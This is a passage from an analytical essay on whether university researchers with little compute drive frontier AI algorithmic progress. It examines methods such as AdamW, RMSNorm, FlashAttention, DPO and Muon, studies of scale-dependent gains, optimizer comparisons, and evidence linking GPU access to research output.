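Here θ is a parameter, η the step size, m the recent average gradient, v the recent average of its square, ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and λ the strength of the decay. The change only moves one term. Loshchilov and Hutter tested it on image classifiers with 11.6 million and 25.6 million parameters, where it cut errors by about 15% compared with Adam, and they warned that others still had to check it on other tasks. By 2018, OpenAI was using it to train a Transformer on language. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives 0.1 as a typical λ for training large language models with it.

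**RMSNorm** keeps the numbers inside a network from growing or shrinking out of control. The earlier method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average from each layer's numbers and divides by their spread. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), Zhang and Sennrich guessed that subtracting the average helped little and left it out. RMSNorm divides each number aᵢ by the root mean square of all n numbers, √((a₁² + … + aₙ²)/n), and multiplies the result by a learned factor.

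In one of Zhang and Sennrich's translation models, 1,000 training steps took 665 seconds with LayerNorm and 501 with RMSNorm, and the translations were about equally good. Across all their models, RMSNorm cut running time by 7% to 64%. They measured these speeds on a single TITAN X, a graphics card that enthusiasts bought for video games. Sennrich also co-wrote the paper on byte-pair encoding, so one academic with modest hardware helped develop two of the seven university methods.

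**FlashAttention** speeds up attention, the part of a Transformer that compares every token with every other. Attention on a text of N tokens produces an N × N table of numbers, which standard software wrote to the GPU's main memory and then read back. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) noticed that GPUs spent most of the time waiting for these transfers. An A100 GPU has up to 80 gigabytes of main memory and a small memory on the chip itself that is about ten times as fast. FlashAttention processes the table in blocks that fit in the faster memory.

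The difficulty is that each row of the table must pass through softmax, a function that needs the largest number and a sum from the entire row. Dao and colleagues keep a running maximum and a running sum for each row, and rescale the earlier results whenever a new block contains a larger number. The result is the same as before, apart from rounding.

For one version of GPT-2, FlashAttention took 13% more arithmetic because the chip recomputes some values instead of storing them. But it cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Training all of GPT-2 was up to three times as fast. Dao and colleagues used the equivalent of about eight A100s. A year later, *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reached 72% of an A100's theoretical maximum speed in training. Meta used the original method in Llama 3.

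AdamW, RMSNorm and FlashAttention all improve on earlier methods. This fits Erdil's argument that researchers with little compute may be relying on discoveries by people who have more. FlashAttention would have been of little use if Google hadn't made attention so important. But companies relied on universities too. Researchers in Montreal introduced attention for translation in 2014, and Sennrich's team was using it in 2015. Google's first Transformers used byte-pair encoding and Adam, which came from academics.

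### Ho's three examples

Ho named three quite different methods as coming from those with the most compute: the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

The Transformer replaced networks that read text one word after another with a design that uses attention to process a whole passage at once. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) trained their large model in three and a half days on 8 P100 GPUs, and it beat the best earlier systems at English-to-German translation. A single H100 could run all the paper's experiments in a little over a day. The Transformer is therefore poor evidence that a team needs a lot of compute to make a major discovery, even though Google had a lot. However, Google may have run many more experiments than it published, and much of the design's value showed up only in larger models.

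Scaling laws, by contrast, took a lot of compute to discover. The best known come from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which showed how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data. DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes, using a total of 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP by Barnett's estimate, about 2,600 times as much as the Transformer took. Even on 16 H100s, those training runs would take half a year. Small runs can't replace the larger ones, because scaling laws describe what changes as models grow.

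Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful reasoning more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the approach famous. Barnett leaves it out because it belongs to post-training, the stage after pretraining, and because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to develop the method. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google had published STaR, a simpler version that trained a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning reached the right answer. So at least part of the idea was available to universities before o1, but companies turned it into frontier models.

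An earlier study, *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), seems to support Ho more strongly. It identified 26 innovations behind the ten largest language models with public documentation. Google, not counting DeepMind, originated 14, OpenAI 5 and Meta 3. Across the ten models, the study counted 55 adoptions of Google's innovations, 19 of OpenAI's and 13 of Meta's.

These numbers don't measure academia's share, because Cottier and colleagues compared companies only with each other. They explain in the appendix that they excluded innovations with only academic affiliations, such as Adam, and counted joint innovations as the company's. LayerNorm, for example, appears as a Google innovation, though two of its three authors were at the University of Toronto and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, worked for both the university and Google. Cottier and colleagues advise particular caution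 with this part of their results because their choice of innovations was somewhat arbitrary.

### Newer methods from outside the frontier companies

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a post-training method from Stanford. Companies had been teaching models to give answers that people prefer in two stages. They first trained a second model to predict which answers people would like, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well with it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaces both stages with one formula. Given a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B to the same question, training reduces

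−log σ( β · [ log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B)) ] )

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability before this training began, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from where it started. In plain terms, the model learns to make A more likely relative to B. The Stanford team tried it on models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that it matched or beat the older methods with almost no tuning. Meta then used it on Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion. DPO simplifies a technique that OpenAI and DeepMind had developed, so it's another case of academics making a company's method cheaper.

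Jordan, Jin and colleagues published the optimizer *Muon* (2024) in a blog post rather than a conference paper. Two of the seven authors, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, were at MIT. The team developed Muon around a public contest to train a model as good as the smallest GPT-2 in the least time on 8 H100s. Contestants eventually cut the time from 45 minutes to 3, according to notes on the contest at Trendshift, and Muon was one of several improvements they used.

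AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, but Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters as one object. An update to a matrix usually pushes hard in a few directions and weakly in the rest. Muon replaces it with one that pushes about equally hard in all of them. It takes an update M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ their strengths, and uses roughly UVᵀ instead. It computes this by repeated matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. Jordan and colleagues report that Muon improves data efficiency by over 30% and adds less than 3% to the running time. They used it to train a model as good as the largest GPT-2 for $175 of compute.

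Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, took Muon to a larger scale. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot had to add AdamW's weight decay and adjust the size of the updates. It then trained a model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot found that Muon was worth about a doubling of compute, according to Lingle, in *AdamW or Muon?*

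*Dion* (2025) raised doubts about using Muon for much larger models, because existing software repeated some of its calculations on many chips. Moonshot still used Muon for Kimi K2 Thinking, and Zhipu AI used it for GLM-5, according to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which calls it "the optimizer of choice" for state-of-the-art language models. Muon now comes with PyTorch, the software that most researchers use to build neural networks.

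Nvidia's open Nemotron models contain a larger piece of university work. They combine attention with Mamba, a design for processing long texts with less computation, which Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao, then at Princeton, introduced in 2023. Dao was also the lead author of FlashAttention. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon did as well as AdamW or better in training one of these hybrid models, with 30 billion parameters. The best results came from training some of Mamba's parameters with AdamW instead, so the model used Mamba, Muon and AdamW, all of which came at least partly from universities.

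### Costs and methods that the papers leave out

Muon shows how much a count based on original papers can miss. At $3 an hour for an H100, $175 buys about 58 hours. Moonshot's test run took about 10²³ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. That is about 71,000 hours on an H100, over a thousand times as much. Academics may be able to find a method with little compute, but someone with far more often has to show that it works in a large model before anyone will risk a frontier run on it. Barnett's figures mostly cover only the discovery of methods, not this later testing.

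Published compute totals also leave out failed experiments and early trials that never reached a paper. If a team tried 50 ideas and published one, the discovery could have taken many times the compute reported. This applies to universities and companies alike, but a company with plenty of chips can run more experiments that fail, so its published totals may understate its advantage.

A count also gives every method the same weight. The Transformer counts as much as RMSNorm, though it brought a much larger compute efficiency gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) stresses that such gains can depend on scale. A rough way to give important methods more weight is to count only the five that Barnett marks as used in both models: the Transformer, byte-pair encoding, AdamW, rotary position embedding (which tells the model where each token is) and ZeRO (which spreads the data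 structures used in training over many chips). Two of the five came from universities, a higher share than 7 of 36, but in such a small group one method more or less would change that share a lot.

The largest gap is the secret methods in closed models, which are all company work. Counting them would lower the universities' share, perhaps by a lot. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, measured on a hard multiple-choice exam, and finds that secret and shared methods matter more for reaching a fixed level of ability with less compute. If that's right, neither secret nor published methods are the main reason the leading models lead.

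## Do ideas found with little compute hold up at large scale?

A shortage of compute could block discovery even for a team with many good ideas, because small experiments may not show which ones are worth keeping. A university group will probably drop a method that does nothing for a small model, even if it would greatly improve a frontier model. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that lots of innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale," according to Epoch AI.

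A method can depend on scale without causing this problem. The Transformer's gain depends on scale, for example, but it is hard to overlook even in tiny runs. Small experiments mislead when a method does nothing, or does harm, at the sizes a small laboratory can afford, or when its benefits fade as models grow. How much scale-dependence supports the middle claim depends on how common such methods are.

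### Where the gains since 2012 came from

By one well-known estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify which methods were responsible.

They began with ablations, experiments that swap out one part of a model to see how much worse it gets. Their main test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

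| Change | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of the simplest common optimizer, SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary position embedding instead of the 2017 method | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| AdamW instead of Adam | about 1 |

Measured in FLOP, RMSNorm and AdamW, both from universities, barely improve on the methods they replaced. But RMSNorm and FlashAttention mainly save time, so this measure undervalues RMSNorm and doesn't count FlashAttention's gains at all.

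The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain. But when the team compared a modern Transformer directly with an LSTM, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of a model for each token) raised the total to about 76-fold. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

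The team trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and Transformers of up to about 29 million, in many sizes, and plotted loss against compute. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss to account for the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to get the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to get it down to 2.5. Modern and 2017-style Transformers, by contrast, improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the gain from all the changes in between stayed small.

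### How two slopes produce a growing gain

The team fitted a formula to each design, where C is the training compute in FLOP:

Transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 / C^0.067

These are straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the exponents are their slopes. Ten times the compute cuts the Transformer's remaining loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. The LSTM needs about 24 times the compute for a 19% cut, because 10^(0.093/0.067) is about 24. So each time the Transformer's compute grows 10-fold, its gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of 2.4 (24/10).

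A Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP has a remaining loss of 3.47. An LSTM needs 6.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to match it, so the gain is about 6. At 10¹⁷ FLOP the gain is 6.2 × 2.4 × 2.4, or about 37. (The published exponents are rounded, so these figures differ slightly from the paper's.)

The gain can rise from 6 to 37 without any new invention. If models grow every year, comparing each year's best model with an old LSTM will make algorithms appear to improve steadily, even if the Transformer was the only new algorithm.

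### Two changes account for most of the total

The MIT team extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for a notable model in 2023. At that level of compute, the total gain since the LSTM is a factor of 3,360. Switching to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better way of dividing compute between model size and data contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Because these gains multiply, the team compared their logarithms. By that measure, the first two make up 88% of the total.

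The factor of 3.7 comes from correcting a mistake made in 2020, when OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and little on more data. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in the OpenAI experiments.

This is the clearest case of a gain that small experiments miss. By the MIT team's formula, correcting the mistake saves about 20% at 10²⁰ FLOP, too little for most teams to notice, but gives an 18-fold gain at 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI made the mistake despite having a lot of compute by 2020 standards, so small experiments can also mislead labs with plenty of compute.

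### How far to trust the extrapolation

Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and under 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated the results to 10²³ FLOP and got a gain of over 20,000. Even the figure of 29 seems to go beyond the data, because by the fitted formula an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach that target.

Small errors in the slopes change the result a lot over such a wide range of compute. When the MIT team increased or decreased the difference between the slopes by 25%, while keeping the lines fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The LSTM's slope could also be too shallow, since researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

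The team didn't test data or post-training directly. This is a serious omission if, as Epoch AI's essay suggests, better data accounts for much of recent progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, reviews what little evidence there is. Reinforcement learning probably needs a fairly capable starting model, because training has nothing to reward if the model never reaches a right answer. Filtering out low-quality data may help less as compute grows, and one paper concludes that with enough compute it's best not to filter at all. Forethought also thinks the MIT paper may understate scale-dependence. The paper treats mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but two other studies estimate gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grow with compute.

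The MIT team ran its final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017. This makes the paper hard to use as evidence that small laboratories can't recognize important methods. If the extrapolation is reliable, a small university experiment was enough to show that the Transformer improves faster with scale than the LSTM. If it isn't, we learn much less from the paper about large models. But the team had the advantage of already knowing which design had won, while a researcher in 2017 would have had to run the same comparison for every promising alternative.

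Forethought used the earlier version of the paper to calculate how much efficiency improves for a developer whose compute never grows. From 2017 to 2025, the estimated gain was 21,400-fold for developers whose training runs grew with the field (doubling every 7 months) and 155-fold for one whose runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP (doubling every 13 months). Almost all of the smaller gain would have come from the Transformer. These figures measure how much a small developer benefits from new methods, not how many it could find itself.

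### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Josephson's essay draws on *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a 2025 paper by his Chicago team (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues). They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but does little, or does harm, at low compute.

They use published results to estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts. They label both compute-dependent. LayerNorm and rotary position embedding, which they label compute-independent, each gave a gain of about 1.7. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances.

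The team's own experiments only weakly support this. The version that Josephson wrote about tested only one compute-dependent method, multi-query attention, which saves memory when a trained model generates text. It isn't meant to make training more efficient, so a poor result in training is little evidence against its value. Its real benefit was also already visible in the 2019 paper that introduced it, where it cut the time to produce each token on a small translation model from 46 microseconds to 3.8.

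The revised paper adds sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the others. The team trained two small versions of GPT-2 and measured each method's gain over a baseline. A gain below 1 means the method needed more compute than the baseline.

| Method | Label | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
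| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| LayerNorm | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| LayerNorm, rotary embedding and FlashAttention together | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two methods improved with size, as the team expected, but the larger model's figures seem to contain an error. At that size, both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542 for sparse attention), which means a gain above 1 by the paper's definition. The methods labeled independent lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size, so the label doesn't fit them well. With only two sizes, it's hard to tell whether either change is a real trend.

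The bigger problem is that a method can be compute-dependent in Sanderson and colleagues' sense and still be found with little compute. The smaller of the two original Transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, which would take an H100 a little over two hours. It matched systems that had used about 20 times as much compute, which gives the low end of the 20-to-50 estimate. Sanderson and colleagues accept that compute-dependent innovations "may often be first identified during smaller-scale experiments."

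Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s for experiments they call small, and that these may be just big enough to show which methods will scale. If he's right, a researcher at Harvard with 16 GPUs has slightly too few to tell which methods will scale, and most academics have far too few.

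### Do optimizer speedups shrink?

Optimizers are a good test because academics can invent them with little compute and have proposed many. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten that supposedly train models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW. Few developers had adopted any of them. The Stanford team suspected that the original comparisons were unfair because inventors had tuned their own optimizers more carefully than AdamW.

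The team made AdamW twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model by changing only the learning rate (the step size) in a standard recipe. Many of the claimed twofold speedups therefore came from comparing new optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW. This problem has little to do with scale, since anyone with enough compute to test a new optimizer on a model that size could have tuned AdamW better.

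After careful tuning, the best new optimizers, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, models trained with Muon did no better on standard benchmarks than those trained with AdamW. From fitted curves, the researchers predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

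By then, Moonshot had trained a trillion-parameter model with a version of Muon. That shows Muon works at a very large scale, though AdamW might have done as well. Three months after the Stanford paper, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a different result. In experiments at New York University, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

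Qiu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how researchers choose settings for larger models. Tuning a large model thoroughly costs too much, so researchers tune a small one and adjust its settings by a rule. Qiu and colleagues derived separate rules for each optimizer. When they instead left the settings unchanged as models grew, the speedup quickly disappeared. When they adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon's speedup fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters.

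Settings matter so much because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. By one estimate, a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so slightly wrong settings can completely hide a 1.4-fold gain.

To address this problem, Wen and colleagues fitted rules for each optimizer's settings, but they checked the rules with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. Muon may have been at a small disadvantage, which could be enough to explain the gap. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) also supports a steady gain. In its experiments, Muon needed 1.4 to 1.7 times less data than AdamW over most of the range, even as training runs got longer relative to the model's size.

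I would therefore not treat the falling speedup as a law of scale.

The 1.1x speedup at 1.2 billion parameters may mostly reflect how hard it is to carry settings from a small model to a large one. But a university group that proposes an optimizer faces the same difficulty, and a company that tries the idea with the wrong settings may discard it. None of these comparisons went beyond 1.4 billion parameters, so they don't show what happens in frontier models.

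### Getting more out of small experiments

Researchers often say that results from models under about 100 million parameters are too erratic to trust. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) blame poor tuning, because small models are very sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

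The team, from Meta and New York University, tried different numbers of settings at each model size. With 4 settings per size, they saw no regular relationship between size and loss. With 64 they saw a rough one, and with 256 they could predict the loss of a model several times larger than any they had used in the fit. Many universities could afford this kind of experiment, because a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU.

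They then tried the method on whether a Transformer should normalize its numbers before or after each layer, a question that had taken the field about three years to settle. Using models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, they got the answer accepted today, which is to normalize before each layer. All the runs together used about as much compute as four or five runs of a billion-parameter model. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is roughly 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about a day on 16 H100s, though the small models would take longer because they use chips less efficiently.

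The result still required judgment. When Lourie and colleagues let each design have its own minimum possible loss, the extrapolated curves suggested that normalizing afterward would eventually do better. They favored the other design, partly because it did better near the data and partly because it was easier to tune. It also helped that they already knew which design had proved better. The method works only for changes to the model. When the data change, the relationship between loss and ability changes too, so small experiments remain a poor guide to data improvements, which may be the largest source of recent progress.

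*Physics of Language Models* (2026) has more direct evidence that the benefits of useful methods can be hard to detect at university scale. It compares designs in 64 training runs, with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. Several differences between designs were clear in these runs but almost undetectable in what the paper calls academic-scale training, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Adding Canon layers cut the data needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model by about 30%. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would occupy 16 H100s for almost three months.

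But results on artificial tasks, using models about 80 times smaller, had predicted several of the differences. Ordinary text mixes many skills together, so a small improvement in one barely shows in the overall score. A task designed around that skill can reveal the improvement at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run. Designing such tasks takes research skill, and someone still has to run the large models to check the predictions.

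### Small groups propose, large ones validate

A small academic group can find and publish a promising method, and a company can then test it in a large model, as Moonshot did with Muon. Epoch AI makes a similar point about training on human preferences and training for reasoning, both of which would probably have been a waste of time with a model like GPT-2. The ideas could have come from small experiments, but confirming that they worked required larger models.

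The richest companies can easily run a test like Moonshot's. It would take a researcher with 16 H100s six months, but OpenAI's research chips could do that much computation in about five minutes. Choosing what to test is harder. If most published speedups shrink or vanish under careful tuning, a company's researchers have to spend time on many failures to find one success like Muon, so the company may prefer to rely on its own ideas.

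Companies may also need academics less as their experiments grow. Forethought argues that more compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to spot. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much that no one with a large cluster could miss it. On this view, companies would eventually have made some of academia's discoveries themselves.

Still, this division of labor makes academic research productive, but dependent on someone else's chips. If every laboratory had been limited to a university's compute, many university methods would have stayed unproven, so we can't tell from the academic record what labor achieves when compute is scarce everywhere. The record does suggest that additional academics could contribute to frontier progress without more chips of their own, as long as someone else can spare chips to test their ideas.

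Universities also depend on outside compute to check whether ideas hold up at scale. The Stanford and New York University teams that disagreed about Muon both ran their experiments on chips that Google provided. When a company privately tests an academic idea and the idea fails, the academics who proposed it may never find out, and then they can't use the failure to choose better ideas.

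## What happens to research output when researchers have more or less compute?

A better test than comparing universities with companies would be to give some researchers more chips than similar researchers have and count what each group discovers. The closest evidence comes from papers that used different amounts of hardware, public programs that give researchers computing time, and companies that compete with about a tenth of the leaders' compute.

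### Do authors with more chips get more citations?

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Hao, Huang and colleagues studied papers about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include today's language models. They used keywords to pick out 5,889 accepted papers on the subject from 34,828 papers at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They then used GPT-4o mini, a language model, to extract the number of GPUs used for each paper, and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

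The median paper used four GPUs. The mean was 46, so a few very large projects must have raised it. In the survey, the median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days.

Only about one paper in six gives the number of GPUs used. Survey respondents gave a number for 288 of their papers, but human readers found one in only 172 of the published versions, and GPT-4o mini in 116. The team could compare the published number with the author's own for 140 papers. In 46% of these, the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated, sometimes for experiments left out of the paper.

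Senior authors at universities wrote 4,851 of the papers and senior authors at companies wrote 1,425. The total of 6,276 is more than 5,889, so it probably includes the rejected papers that the team also collected. Company and university papers reported similar numbers of GPUs, although companies dominated at the highest hardware speeds. The compute divide mostly disappears in published work, perhaps because companies don't publish their largest experiments.

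Papers that used more GPUs had slightly more citations. The link was stronger when Hao and colleagues measured total hardware speed instead, which makes sense because four new chips can be several times as fast as four old ones. They draw conflicting lessons from this. In the discussion section, they warn that more GPUs don't inherently bring more impact, but in the conclusion they describe an advantage that "translates into a higher likelihood of publishing in top venues." The evidence for the second statement is thin and comes mainly from one conference, where accepted papers used more GPUs on average than rejected papers, but the two distributions were very similar.

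Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) analyzed a narrower field more carefully in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. They gathered 13,921 papers from the 2020 to 2025 meetings of three language-processing conferences. When a paper gave both the type and the number of GPUs, they multiplied the number by the chip's peak speed. The median in 2025 was 1,248 TFLOP/s, the combined peak speed of four A100s.

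Among 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, ten times the GPU capability was associated with a citation rank 3.52 percentiles higher (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 5.77). The ranking compares each paper with others on the same topic from the same year, and the estimate adjusts for the conference, the size of the team and the number of organizations involved.

Adding GPU capability to the statistical model raised the share of variance it explained by only 0.42 percentage points. Knowing a paper's hardware barely helps to predict its citation rank, because so many other things affect citations. But this figure doesn't measure how much citations change with compute. On another measure, ten times the capability was associated with 61% more expected citations. Both results can be true because a few highly cited papers can raise the average a lot without moving the typical paper's rank. However, when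 Chen and colleagues used citation percentiles from a different database, the rise was only 1.26 percentiles and could easily have been due to chance.

GPU capability was also much more concentrated than citations. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most GPU capability accounted for 84% to 90% of total capability, but only 27% to 32% of citations. Of these papers, 14.5% were among the most-cited 10%, compared with 9.1% of the others.

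### Why this doesn't show what chips cause

Neither team claims to have measured cause and effect. Successful researchers attract grants and GPUs as well as citations, and research groups often give their chips to the projects that already look most promising. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the authors' earlier citations, their experience and the standing of their institutions, the rise shrank from 3.13 to 2.74 percentiles in a slightly smaller sample, so track records explain a little of the link. They could not adjust for how good each idea was before the project used any compute, because no database records it.

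Other biases probably hide some of compute's effect. A researcher with two GPUs may study syntax instead of language modeling because syntax papers use less hardware, and comparing papers only within a topic misses that choice. Samples of papers also exclude projects that researchers gave up for lack of chips. Finally, a team that sends a million questions to a company's model may use a lot of compute without reporting any GPUs.

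Citations are also a poor measure of frontier advances. Only 13% of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified focused on pretraining, the stage that all 36 methods on Barnett's list belong to. Almost half were about using already-trained models. A popular dataset can collect thousands of citations without improving any frontier model. Muon, which Moonshot used to train a trillion-parameter model, first appeared in a blog post that neither study would have counted.

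Nearly all of these papers also used far less compute than frontier projects. If the median project ran four A100s continuously for all 123 days, it would have used roughly 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. DeepSeek's R1 used over 700 times as much for training alone. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that moving from four GPUs to 40 is associated with slightly more citations. That result can't be extrapolated to 40,000 GPUs, because researchers with that many chips can run different kinds of experiments, such as the 400 training runs behind the Chinchilla scaling laws.

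### Programs that give academics compute

Governments have begun to give academics computing time, which could create a fairer comparison. Britain's AI Research Resource started with £250 million and two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. In November 2026 the British government published a baseline evaluation by the consultancy London Economics. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that 43 universities ran 414 projects on the machines. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority said access was worth the time it took to get.

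These are users' opinions of their own work. Salmon mentions no comparison with researchers who lacked access to the machines, so it's unclear how many of the innovations would have happened anyway. It's also unclear how many concern AI methods. A comparison might have been hard to make, because the machines had enough capacity to meet demand during the period studied, which would leave few rejected applicants to compare with the successful ones.

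The spare capacity is a little surprising given the demand for GPUs at Harvard, and it may not last. According to the evaluation, demand is starting to reach the limits of the British system. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that AI research is adding to the demand on Australia's already overstretched public supercomputers and pushing academics toward private facilities.

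The American counterpart is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF). *NAIRR at 2 years*, NSF's review, reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, and NSF says the program had passed 800 projects by September 2026. The projects it highlights include a model that identifies crop pests, software that plans radiation treatment for cervical cancer, and a simulator that tests whether AI systems can untie knots. None of these is an attempt to make frontier models more capable. The review describes what people did with the compute but doesn't compare them with anyone who lacked it.

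A comparison group may exist, though. Slides from the NAIRR Pilot list more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects. The program presumably turned down some of the other 250 or so, but some may still have been under review. If reviewers scored each proposal, an economist could compare projects just above the cutoff with projects just below it. The two groups would be about equally promising, but only one would have received computing time. The test would be better if the program chose at random among the borderline proposals. New York's Empire AI, where more than 300 projects were waiting for a new machine, might allow a similar test if the most promising projects didn't go first.

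Simply comparing researchers who use national computing resources with those who don't would mislead. Researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the United States, made up about 71% of users from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). If users published better papers, the reason might just be that they worked at stronger universities.

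Even a well-designed evaluation of NAIRR would measure only the effect of small amounts of compute. Two of NAIRR's machines, Delta and DeltaAI, provide its projects with 2.6 million A100-hours a year, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*. That is about 300 A100s running nonstop, and OpenAI's research chips could supply the same amount of compute in about an hour. An evaluation could show whether academics find more with 40 chips than with four, which would help to test the middle claim at the scale where academics work, but it would show little about what they could find with a company's budget.

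### When universities got their first computers

The best natural experiment of this kind is about 70 years old. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) traces 2,200 computer installations at 184 American universities up to the early 1970s. Early computers were so expensive that universities got them in different years. A UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951, about $15 million today. The paper could therefore compare universities that had just installed a computer with those still waiting for one.

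A university that could raise the money for a computer might have been improving anyway, so they also compared fields within each university. They used papers from 1940 to 1944, before digital computers, to identify the fields that depended most on numerical work. If a university was simply improving overall, its art historians should have gained as much as its numerical analysts, so any extra gain in the calculation-heavy fields is more likely to come from the computer.

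A first computer raised publications in the physical sciences by 15% and citations by 22%, relative to other fields at the same university. In the social sciences, the gains were 10% and 32%. These gains appeared within years of installation.

This is better evidence that compute raises output than anything in the two studies of AI papers. But a university with a new computer may also have hired more people who wanted to use it, so some of the gain may have come from additional labor. Publications are also as poor a measure of major discoveries here as they are in AI.

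Two cruder studies also link more compute to better research performance. A Clemson University team compared 212 institutions with and without one of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, accounting for faculty numbers and new graduate students' test scores. Institutions with one had the largest advantage in chemistry, according to HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015). The comparison is weak because rich universities can afford both supercomputers and better chemists. Wang, Quang Huynh and Tang (2026), in *Powering Innovation*, used a before-and-after design with a comparison group and found that access to a high-performance computing platform made universities significantly more efficient at producing innovations.

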